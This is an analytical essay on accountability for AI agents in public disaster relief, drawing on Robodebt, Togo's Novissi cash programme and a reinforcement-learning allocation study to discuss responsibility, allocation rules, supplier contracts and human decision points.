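When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued against holding only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole responsible. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he adds that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that the gesture often ends the search for others who were responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each one did.

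Thompson starts with individuals. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions helped cause it and she did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. He thinks this test holds more people responsible than it seems to, provided investigators describe the outcome narrowly. For example, they may find nobody who caused "the shortage in the eastern town" but still identify the person who approved a damage map without comparing it with field reports. Ignorance does not always excuse an official, because some failures are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them. The relief director should have planned for an error in the maps even though she could not have known which map would be wrong.

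Thompson accepts that the harm may still exceed everything the individuals did. He therefore wants organisations to name people in advance who will monitor the organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect that duty, a forum knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the failure. He wants new posts for this because adding the duty to existing jobs would not be enough. In a relief authority, such a person could maintain the responsibility table and review it whenever the law, the staff or the software changes. That person might have caught the misunderstanding between lawyers and policy staff that led to Australia's 964 cancelled payments.

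Thompson supports the proposal with three American cases. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and he argues that this weakened its reforms because its findings didn't show which posts to redesign. The other cases are the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007. The cases illustrate his proposal well, but they don't show that organisations with such posts fail less often.

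### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be unclear who is responsible for it, whether or not they use technology. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a separate problem because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

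The argument assumes that responsibility requires foresight and control, and that operators of learning machines lack both. The second assumption is only partly true of a relief agent. Nobody can list every sequence of steps the agent might take, but officials can predict kinds of failure, such as reserving stock based on an old map, and they control which tools it has. Giving an untested agent access to the whole warehouse is a foreseeable mistake, even if the particular misallocation surprises everyone.

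Some failures would remain that no competent official could have expected. One reply is that an organisation can take responsibility for those in advance. Before the flood season, the authority could publicly commit to explaining what the agent does, correcting its mistakes, and compensating people it harms without requiring proof that an official was careless. Strict liability already works like this in some areas of law, where the keeper of a dangerous animal, for example, may owe compensation even if she took every precaution.

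Such a promise does not make anybody blameworthy for an unforeseeable error, so it does not close Matthias's gap in blame. It does give a flooded family someone who must answer their questions and compensate them, which will probably matter more to most families than finding a culprit. But unless the authority sets money aside and lets a court or ombudsman enforce the promise, it is the same empty gesture that Thompson criticises in leaders.

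### Operators and designers

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argued that the nearest operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the technology. Her 2019 article discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where accounts of operator error drew attention away from the design of the systems. These cases don't establish how often blame shifts this way.

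In the flood, the duty officer is the obvious person to hold answerable. She has minutes to read a dispatch list that looks sensible, and automation bias makes her more likely to accept it. If the table made her answerable for "the allocation", she would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Her entry should cover only what she could see and stop, so she would answer for ignoring an alarm, for example. According to a review of Thompson's book *Restoring Responsibility*, he places most responsibility for institutional failings on the people who design institutions, and judges junior officials by what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances. That seems a fair standard for the duty officer.

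Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis explained in 2002 how designers gain this power. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and judge their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter facts into software that guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles the cases, and most of the remaining staff build it, maintain it or help the public use it. Discretion moves from caseworkers to the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turn the law into code. A programmer who chooses a 30% fall as the proxy affects every claim, while a caseworker who misjudges one farm worker's lost income affects only that claim.

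Bovens and Zouridis wrote about fixed-rule systems, such as the one that handled Dutch student grants. An AI agent also chooses steps that no programmer wrote down. Designers still choose its data, tools and limits, so the technical team needs its own row in the table, and its leader should be required to refer policy choices to someone with the authority to make them.

### Santoro's case against relying on final review

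Michael Santoro, a management professor, applies a similar idea to agents in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026). He argues that a person who reviews outputs comes in too late, because designers have already fixed the objectives, data and trade-offs that determine which outputs are possible. Many bad results come from systems that work exactly as designed, so a reviewer looking for malfunctions finds nothing wrong. Santoro calls reliance on such review the "oversight fallacy".

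Santoro's main example is an invented city that lets a platform balance costs, environmental targets and performance by itself. Investment gradually shifts to districts that already do well. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain the trade-offs. Santoro wants governments to set limits before deployment on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause for review or retraining. He also separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding how much efficiency to give up for equity. In the responsibility table, administrative errors belong mainly to the agency and its technical team, and political errors to the minister.

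Santoro shows that final review can't be enough when the reviewer can't see or change the aims. Because his city is invented and he offers no measurements, he doesn't show how often this happens, or that design choices do more harm than malfunctions. He also doesn't show that final review is useless. An official who knows that a pumping station has failed can stop a truck from going to the wrong town, even if someone else set the weights.

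Approval before deployment can fail too. Politicians approved Australia's Robodebt scheme at the design stage, when Santoro wants the important choices made, but officials had left the scheme's central feature out of the proposal.

### Who designed, approved and defended Robodebt

Robodebt averaged a person's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights, then compared the average with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received benefits. Her average was $500 a fortnight, so the system flagged her truthful reports of zero earnings. She had to prove her reports were correct, and if she couldn't, the government demanded money back.

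The rule was fixed, so anyone who knew that casual workers' incomes vary could have predicted the error. There was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, yet it took more than a decade to work out who should answer for the scheme.

Officers of the Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, designed the scheme in late 2014 and early 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examines what those officers told others. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had warned that this use of averaging was unlawful. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then led Social Services officers to believe that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it was central. The commission found that he intentionally misled them and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It also blamed a rushed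 timetable, pressure from a senior executive, and a compliance branch that knew very little social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers.

Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised further work on the proposal in February 2015. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. The submission mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. Committee members met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and mostly read short summaries from the finance department. A royal commission later referred Morrison for investigation over the misleading submission. The anti-corruption commission cleared him because he had relied on his department's advice, as ministers have to, but it still described ministers as ultimately responsible for defective submissions, even if they are not personally at fault.

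A minister's signature is therefore weak evidence that she chose an allocation rule. The responsibility table should link to the document she signed, which should state in plain words what the agent will do and who will wait longer as a result. The anti-corruption commission observed that a similar rule for legality would be the most effective way to prevent a repeat. Under this rule, a competent independent lawyer would confirm in writing that such a measure is lawful, and cabinet would receive the opinion with the proposal. The commission made no recommendation because it considered the royal commission's earlier recommendations sufficient.

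Officials then defended the scheme when outsiders questioned it. In early 2017, after widespread criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the investigators, and the anti-corruption commission found that this was also serious corrupt conduct. That April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme met legal requirements.

The Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate. It found that her successor, Renée Leon, misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in March 2019 by calling it "not uncertain". The scheme ended that November, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

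### Which forums acted, and who bore the consequences

Ordinary appeals did little to stop Robodebt. Tribunals could replace wrong decisions with correct ones, but *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on automation in Australian social services, reports that they corrected only about 0.05% of the debts. The chapter says the government "gamed" this kind of review. Some tribunal members rejected debts calculated by averaging, but first-level rulings were not public, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where rulings were published. It could therefore lose individual cases and keep using the method on everyone else.

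Judicial review and class actions finally stopped the scheme. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the court approved that sum, including legal costs, in 2021, and the government consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment would be roughly $3,800 if all of them qualify. The law firm running the settlement expects to pay fixed sums between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The total cost to taxpayers exceeds $2.4 billion.

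The consequences for officials were much lighter. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct 97 times, with Campbell responsible for 12 of the breaches and Leon for 13. It could not punish either of them because both had left. They only have to disclose the findings, when asked, if they seek public service work within five years. The commission's *Part A* recounts that Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 because former agency heads disputed the power to investigate them. Four of the other ten still worked for the government. The recommended penalties included reprimands, fines and demotions, and one of the four retired before the penalty took effect. According to Information Age, Campbell said she had become a "scapegoat".

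Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. It argued that it could not impose sanctions and that the royal commission had already explored the conduct fully. It later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but not by the other four people, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer either case to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

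Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government released the royal commission's sealed chapter the next day and told parliament that all resulting investigations had finished. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

Thompson's many hands and Bovens and Zouridis's account of designers fit this history well. Elish's crumple zone fits less well because the published findings named senior people. The Public Service Commission also acknowledged that front-line and junior staff had raised concerns that nobody acted on. The people who received the debt notices suffered most, and they had no control over the system.

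A relief authority should therefore check that disciplinary rules still apply to officials who resign. Junior staff need a way to reach the audit office or ombudsman without going through their managers. The ombudsman should also be able to get the original legal advice and test results directly, because the ombudsman in 2017 relied on an account from officials who had something to hide.

### Six German officials on oversight after approval

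Oversight can also lapse when nobody is hiding anything. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. The officials said that separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and that these units could often veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when starting a project, using a new kind of data or adding a feature. The agencies generally did not treat oversight as continuing work after approval or deployment.

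Relations between the project teams and the compliance units were often adversarial. Some interviewees said that teams censored themselves or reduced a project's scope before asking for approval. Staff outside the digital units tended to have few digital skills and heavy workloads, so they saw supervising new tools as an extra burden. Projects went better where specialists from several units sat on one steering team.

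Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will make these problems worse. An agent acts too often for a separate unit to approve each action, and its work crosses departmental boundaries. Schmitz and colleagues would give more oversight to the departments that use the agent, but keep some central control because the people watching the agent may be influenced by it.

This evidence is thin. The researchers interviewed only six officials, all German, whom they recruited through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. The officials described how their agencies oversee existing digital projects, and the researchers inferred their conclusions about AI agents from those accounts. But the pattern is easy to recognise, and an authority can check for it by asking who looked at the system last month. If nobody did, the table needs a named person in the relief department who reviews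 the agent's work regularly and can call the compliance units back in.

### What a contract with the supplier must secure

The supplier may hold much of the information that officials need to answer for an agent. Santoro suggests using procurement to get it, by requiring companies to demonstrate how their systems implement the government's limits before they can win the contract. The authority has the most leverage at that stage, because changing suppliers after the award can take months.

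The contract should give the authority complete activity logs in a form its own staff and outside auditors can read. It should require the supplier to announce model changes and let the authority test them before they take effect, since an update the night before a flood could change how the agent ranks requests. Authority staff need to be able to stop the agent without calling the supplier. The supplier should also have to report faults it finds while working with other customers, and provide people who can give evidence to a court or inquiry. A confidentiality clause must not prevent this.

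A company that sells a relief agent may rent the model from another company. The same obligations must then apply to the model's provider, or the seller may be unable to explain a change the provider made.

The contract also determines who pays for losses. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for instance at one year's fees. If those fees are $300,000 and a misdirected operation causes $5 million in losses, the authority could have to cover the remaining $4.7 million. A higher cap or compulsory insurance would reduce the authority's share, but probably raise the contract price.

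None of these terms moves the public duty to the supplier. The law gave the authority the power to allocate relief, and a private agreement can't change that. A resident of the eastern town has no contract with the supplier and may have no claim against it. Parliament can question a minister about the allocation and remove her, but it can't remove the supplier's managers. Even if the supplier has promised to cover the authority's losses, the authority has to answer the resident's claim first and recover the money afterwards.

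In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. This was a small consumer claim against a private company, so it doesn't settle what a public authority owes. But an authority that blamed its AI agent or its supplier would probably fare no better, because its duties to the public are usually wider than an airline's.

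Officials designed Robodebt themselves, so we can learn little from it about suppliers. Those officials at least had access to their own system and legal advice. A relief director whose supplier withholds the logs would have to explain to the audit office a decision she cannot reconstruct. If a company refuses to provide the logs, the authority should buy from another.

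## Set the allocation rule and check the data

An agent that allocates relief needs an objective, and the objective largely determines who goes without. Even a neutral-sounding objective such as "reach as many people as possible" can lead the agent to send every truck to the towns with the best roads. The responsibility table makes the minister accountable for choosing the objective, so she should choose it openly before the disaster. Otherwise a programmer will choose it, or the agent's language model will when it interprets a vague instruction. As Santoro argues, a person who reviews the results later sees only plans that already reflect the choice.

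The authority also has to check the numbers the rule uses. A fair rule applied to a wrong count can leave a district short of aid even though the records show equal treatment.

### Four districts and 9,000 water kits

Suppose an authority has 9,000 water kits, one per household, and 120 truck-hours in which to deliver them. Four districts need water.

| District | Households in need | Truck-hours per 100 kits | Truck-hours to serve everyone |
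| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6,000 | 1 | 60 |
| B | 4,000 | 1 | 40 |
| C | 2,000 | 4 | 80 |
| D | 3,000 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 15,000 | | 240 |

The authority has 60% of the kits it needs but only half of the truck time.

If the objective is to serve the most households, the agent can send 6,000 kits to A and 3,000 to B. This uses every kit and only 90 truck-hours, but C and D get nothing.

Other plans also serve 9,000 households. Redirecting 100 kits from A to D takes one extra truck-hour, and redirecting them to C takes three. With the 30 spare truck-hours, the agent could send 4,300 kits to A, 2,900 to B, 600 to C and 1,200 to D. If the official's only instruction is "serve the most households", both plans score the same, and how many kits C and D receive depends on how the software breaks ties.

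Under equal shares, each district receives kits for the same fraction of its households. There are enough kits for 60% of households, but the trucks can deliver enough for only 50%. District A gets 3,000 kits, B 2,000, C 1,000 and D 1,500, so 7,500 households receive water and 1,500 kits stay in the warehouse.

The effect of giving priority to the worst off depends on what "worst off" means. If it means the district with the lowest coverage, the result is the same as equal shares, because no plan can raise coverage above half in all four districts. If it means the people in most danger, and households in C have no other water while people elsewhere can boil water from wells, then C comes first. Serving all of C takes 80 truck-hours. The other 40 are enough to deliver 4,000 kits to A, or 2,000 to D if D ranks second.

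| Rule | A | B | C | D | Households served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most households, no tie-break | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Most households, more even split | 4,300 | 2,900 | 600 | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| Equal shares of need | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| C first, then most households | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| C first, then D | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

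### The case for each rule

Serving the most households gives each household the same weight. Once the trucks are fully used, one truck-hour delivers 100 kits in A and 25 in C, so each household served in C leaves four in A without water, which is hard to justify to those four. But A's advantage is its road, and nobody in C chose to be harder to reach. If the road to C stays blocked, the same calculation will exclude C again tomorrow, so a plan that is defensible for one day may become indefensible over a week.

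Under equal shares, a household's chance of getting water doesn't depend on where it lives, and anyone can check the result with a simple division. Compared with the more even of the two plans that serve 9,000 households, equal shares bring water to 700 more households in C and D but 2,200 fewer in A and B. People who agree on every fact in the example can still disagree about whether to make that exchange. Somebody also has to decide which half of each district receives the kits.

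The argument for putting the worst off first is that a relief kit does more for a household with no water than for one with a well. This argument is strongest when delay causes illness or death. But an absolute rule of putting the worst off first sets no limit on what everyone else gives up. It also requires officials to know how badly off people are, which they may not on the first day.

An authority can choose something in between by putting a number on the priority it gives poorer people. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) does this in evaluating a cash programme in Togo. It measures a person's welfare as y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where y is daily consumption in dollars and ρ sets how much extra weight poorer people get. The paper uses a ρ of 3, so a small extra payment to someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as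 much as the same payment to someone living on $2. With a ρ of 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm, it would count twice as much, and with a ρ of 0 it would count the same. Data on poverty can't settle which value is right, so if an agent's settings include a number like this, the minister should know what it is.

### Choosing a rule when people disagree

Health services have long faced a similar problem because they cannot pay for every treatment. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a procedure called accountability for reasonableness for deciding what to fund. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that the procedure is based on the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles of fair distribution.

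*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the procedure's four conditions. Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people, meaning people who want terms they can justify to each other, can accept as relevant. The public must be able to see the decisions and the reasons. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the decision-makers must be able to revise it. Finally, someone must enforce the first three conditions.

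The minister could publish the table of plans for the water kits before the flood season, say which rule she prefers and why, and invite the four districts to respond. Relevant reasons include the state of C's road but not how C voted. During the flood, the mayor of C could bring new evidence, such as a contaminated well, and the incident commander could change the next day's plan. The audit office could later check whether the software applied the published rule.

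The procedure does not determine the rule. *The ethical canary* (2024), an article on setting priorities in healthcare, reports the criticism that the requirement of relevant reasons is too vague to settle much. Residents of A can cite their larger population, and residents of C can cite their greater danger. Both reasons are relevant, and the minister still has to decide between them.

Daniels and Sabin also suggest that people will find decisions made this way more acceptable, but evidence from hospital budgets may not hold for a flooded town. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* applies the framework to intensive care, where scarcity is similarly urgent, but it analyses ethical recommendations and does not measure patients' reactions. The stronger reason to use the procedure is that it records a named person's reasons, which a court or parliament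 can then judge. Most of the work has to happen before the disaster, because there is no time for consultation once aid is ready to deliver.

### When District D reports too few households

Suppose the authority has chosen equal shares, but D reports only 1,000 households in need instead of 3,000, perhaps because the phone network is down or the district office is flooded.

Meeting all reported need would take 200 truck-hours, so 120 truck-hours cover 60% of it. The agent sends 3,600 kits to A, 2,400 to B, 1,200 to C and 600 to D. The screen shows 60% coverage in every district, but D has 3,000 households, so its 600 kits reach only 20% of them.

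This plan serves 7,800 households, 300 more than the plan based on the correct count, so an official who checks only total deliveries and reported equality sees an improvement in both.

Announcing that every district will get the same share of its reported need gives each district a reason to overstate that need. If D reported 6,000 households, the trucks could cover 40% of reported need in every district. D would get 2,400 kits, enough for 80% of its real need, while the other districts would get enough for 40% of theirs.

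The authority can compare each report with data the district did not supply, such as the number of homes there before the flood and the share of them in the flooded area. It should treat a low count from an area without phone signal as missing data and send someone to look. Counts from a model also need checking. In 2016, Malawi's drought insurance model greatly underestimated the number of people in need because of a wrong assumption about crops.

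It also helps to hold back some truck time until someone has checked D's report. If the authority reserves 18 of the 120 truck-hours, the first deliveries cover 51% of reported need, which means 510 kits for D. If the true count is 3,000, the trucks can use the reserved hours to deliver another 900 kits there, bringing D to 47%, close to the others' 51%. If the report was right, the trucks spend the 18 hours on all four districts, and the check has only delayed those deliveries.

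### How Togo chose whom to pay

Togo's government had to set priorities with limited data in 2020. COVID-19 lockdowns had stopped many people from working, and in April the government launched Novissi, a programme that sent cash to people's phones. The government had no register of who was poor, and the last census, from 2011, did not record household wealth. The first phase paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom officials identified by the occupations listed in a voter registry.

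For a rural phase that began in November, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. This gives priority to the worst off, defined as the people with the lowest consumption. They had enough money for 29% of the people who registered.

Aiken and colleagues, who helped design this phase and then evaluated it, chose the recipients in two steps. They first took public estimates of wealth, based on satellite images, for squares of land 2.4 km wide and averaged them for each canton.

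They then needed an estimate for each person. In September 2020, Togo's statistical institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone about their households and possessions. The researchers used a formula called a proxy means test to estimate each respondent's consumption from the answers. They matched these estimates to the respondents' phone records, which include when and from where someone calls and how much mobile money they receive, but not what they say. They used the matched data to train a machine-learning model to estimate consumption from roughly 1,000 measures of phone use, so that it could do the same for subscribers who hadn't been surveyed. The survey respondents had consented to having their phone records matched to their answers, but the model scored every active subscriber.

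An applicant qualified if she was registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons and the model estimated her consumption at less than $1.25 a day. She applied from a basic phone and received the money on it.

### How well the phone model selected people

To evaluate the selection, the researchers simulated several methods on survey data and counted how many of the poorest 29% each one missed. They did this for the actual rural programme and for a hypothetical nationwide one. The figures below cover only people or households with an active phone.

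| Method | Missed in the rural programme | Missed in a nationwide programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Agricultural workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Full registry with an asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Full registry with a ten-question scorecard | No data | 40% |
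| Full registry with a proxy means test | No data | 37% |

The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic methods the government was considering. These are relative changes. The error rate fell from 67% to 53% in the rural programme (21%) and from 52% to 50% in the nationwide simulation (4%). The phone model's exclusion errors were 9–35% higher than those of a full social registry, but Togo had no such registry. The best registry result is probably overstated, because the researchers built and tested its formula on the same survey.

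The phone model was therefore a reasonable choice for the rural programme, since it beat everything else the government could have done in time. It still missed 53 of every 100 of the poorest subscribers, though a lottery would have missed 70.

A much simpler rule, paying agricultural workers first, would have missed slightly fewer poor households nationwide than the phone model did. An applicant can also understand and dispute her recorded occupation far more easily than 1,000 measures of phone use. But the phone model did better in the rural programme, where most people are poor and many of them farm. An authority should test a plain rule like this alongside any model, so that it knows how much accuracy it gains by using a model whose decisions it can't easily explain.

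These error rates also depend on how the researchers defined poverty. In the rural test, they used the proxy means test, which accounts for only about 48% of the variation in what people consume. Some people counted as wrongly rejected by the model may therefore not have been among the poorest, and some of the choices counted as correct may have been wrong.

### People without phones

Novissi could not pay anyone without access to a phone. In a 2018–19 survey, 65% of adults owned a phone and 85% of households had at least one. In rural areas, 71% of men but 33% of women owned one. Ownership had probably risen by the rural phase. Households that gave the survey team no phone number were poorer, consuming $1.75 per person a day compared with $2.56 for the others.

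The 53% error rate does not cover people without a phone subscription, because the researchers calculated it from a survey of phone subscribers. If only half of the poorest rural adults had an active SIM card, a model that picked 47% of those who had one would select less than a quarter of the whole group.

The fairness audit has the same limit. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not systematically rank women, or any ethnic or religious group, as richer than they were. But they checked only households with phone records, so the audit could not detect the exclusion of women without phones. Officials who read that a model shows no bias against women should check which women the audit included.

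Phone owners dropped out at several stages too. About 40% of people in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model could not score up to 27% of registrations because their SIM cards had no recent history. The same person may face several of these obstacles, so multiplying the percentages would not reliably give the share of people reached.

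A relief authority that selects people through phone data should offer another way to apply, such as a desk at a clinic or shelter, and set aside part of the budget for people who use it. Otherwise, phone applicants may use up the money before anyone else can apply.

Selection also becomes less accurate as the model and its data age. When the researchers used a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10–14%, almost as much as the model had gained over geographic selection. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019. A model trained after one flood may therefore be little better than geographic selection by the time of the next.

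### Later evaluations

The researchers also ran a randomised trial of the rural programme (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*). Of 49,083 eligible people, 27,673 started receiving five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50 straight away. The others got the same total later and did not know it was coming. Before they were paid, a phone survey found small improvements among the people already paid, of 0.06 standard deviations in food security and 0.07 in mental health.

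The trial supports the cash payments but does not test how recipients were selected, because the model had already classified everyone in both groups as poor. The researchers could not detect the same improvements from phone records alone, so an authority that monitored its relief work through those records instead of asking people would have missed the effect.

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compares phone-based predictions with surveys in Togo, Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and Afghanistan. For household assets, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across countries, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For food security it was only 0.04 to 0.17, and for income it was close to zero. In the two countries with national samples, asset predictions were less accurate among rural people than across the whole country.

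Phone data can therefore help identify people who have been poor for a long time, but they are of little use for identifying who is hungry this week. After a flood, current hunger often matters more than long-term poverty. A shopkeeper who lost her stock and her house yesterday still has the phone history of a fairly prosperous person. The researchers behind Novissi warned in 2022 that the people hit hardest by a natural disaster may not be the poorest, and suggested training a model to detect sudden falls in consumption instead. The 2026 results make that look difficult, although they rely on only one round of survey data per country, which is not enough to test whether phone records reveal changes over time.

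Combining data sources may work better than using one. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports AUC scores from a study of an Afghan programme for extremely poor households. AUC measures how well a method ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Phone data scored 0.68, an asset survey 0.73 and a consumption survey 0.71. Phone data combined with survey-based measures scored 0.78.

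Other governments and charities have since adapted the method. J-PAL, a research network that supported the work in Togo, reports in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* that a 2025 pilot in the Malawian city of Mzuzu cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and reduced operating costs by 40%. The article does not report how many poor households the faster process missed.

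### Allocation rules that software learns

In Novissi, people wrote the rule and a model estimated one of its inputs. Software can also learn through trial and error in a simulation how to allocate supplies, a method called reinforcement learning. Its designers write a formula, called the reward, that scores each day's result. The software tries many allocations and gradually favours those that score well.

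*CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) trained such a system for a network of six relief centres. Every day, each centre decides how much of its perishable stock to distribute locally, keep in reserve or send to the other centres. It knows its own stock and demand, but the only information it gets about the other centres is the share of demand each one met the day before.

The reward has three parts, and each is a distributive choice:

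- It adds 2 times the share of demand met at the worst-served centre.
- It subtracts 3 times the average distance between each centre's share and the mean of all the centres.
- If the network as a whole meets less than 60% of demand, it subtracts 4 times the shortfall.

The third part is there because centres could otherwise achieve equality by serving everyone equally badly.

For the four districts, this formula gives equal shares a score of 0.60, the more even plan that serves 9,000 households 0.04, and the plan that gives C and D nothing −1.31. If someone changed the 4 to a 10, the score for equal shares would fall to 0 and the 9,000-household plan would score slightly higher. Changing that one number in the software would give water to 2,200 more households in A and B and take it away from 700 in C and D.

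The formula also gives higher scores when districts under-report. If D reports 1,000 households instead of 3,000, the equal-shares plan based on that figure appears to score 1.20, twice the score of the plan based on the correct count. Its true score is −0.37. Software trained on reported figures could learn to favour districts that under-report, because covering their reported households takes fewer kits.

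Chowdhury and colleagues tested the trained system on a simulation of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022, with one relief centre in each of six counties. They compared it with simpler rules, including one in which each centre serves its own residents first and then splits any surplus equally among the other five, up to its daily transport limit.

| Method | Share of all demand met | Share met at the worst-served centre | Average distance from the mean |
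| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No transfers | 73% | 28% | 25 points |
| Equal sharing of surplus | 75% | 42% | 18 points |
| Learned system | 69% | 45% | 13 points |

The learned system produced the best result for the worst-served centre and the most even distribution, as its reward was designed to achieve, but it met less of the total demand than making no transfers. Most of the improvement for the worst-served centre came from sharing surplus, by whatever method. Compared with equal sharing, the learned system raised that centre's result by about three points but lowered the share of total demand met by six. In a separate set of simulated disasters, its gain over equal sharing for the worst-served centre was too small to rule out chance, and equal sharing did better in disasters that faded quickly.

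Much of the evenness between counties came from meeting less of the demand in Lee County, whose centre had the surplus. That centre met 92% of demand without transfers, 86% with equal sharing and 77% under the learned system. In Charlotte County, the worst hit, the learned system raised the share of demand met from 35% to 55%.

This is a simulation, and its numbers should not guide a real operation. The researchers inferred local needs from power cuts and applications for federal aid, and based normal supplies on the records of a food bank network. They did not include transport costs.

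The two methods differ in accountability whatever those numbers are. If a Lee resident asks why food left her county under equal sharing, the manager can answer that the centre served everyone who came that day and sent on what remained. The resident can check this against the day's records. Under the learned system, the manager can show her the reward formula, but she can't tell from it why a particular load went to Charlotte that morning. A neural network made that decision after 30,000 training runs on a set of 160 simulated emergencies, and nobody can read a rule in the network.

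Chowdhury and colleagues advise managers to state whether they prioritise total deliveries or the worst-served community, and to limit how far service may fall at a centre that gives supplies away. An authority can enforce this limit with a simple program, separate from the learned system, that blocks, for example, any transfer expected to take Lee below 85%. The researchers did not test their system with such a limit, so an authority would have to run its own simulation to find out how much of Charlotte's gain would remain.

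## Decide what stays with humans

A limit on how much an agent may take from one relief centre settles one decision before the disaster. The authority also has to sort the agent's other possible actions into three groups. The agent can take some actions by itself, within written limits. It can propose others, which take effect only after a named official approves them. The rest are reserved for people; the agent may supply facts or calculate each option's effects, but an official has to choose and give her own reasons.

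The US State Department's acting chief data and AI officer said in April 2026 that agents could stress-test foreign policy but staff would make the decisions, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). Relief decisions are harder to divide between agents and staff by subject, because moving water supplies can be routine or grave depending on the amount and who loses it.

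### Five tests for sorting actions

An official can sort an action by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the law require a person to weigh the circumstances or form a view? If so, a person must decide.
2. Does the action give one group less so that another gets more? If so, a person should decide, unless someone with the authority to make that trade has already settled it in the allocation rule.
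3. How badly could a mistake hurt the worst-affected household, and how many households would it affect?
4. Could staff undo the mistake before it hurts anyone? They can cancel a stock reservation in seconds, but a truck two hours up the road to District C needs two hours to come back.
5. How long can people safely wait for an official to check?

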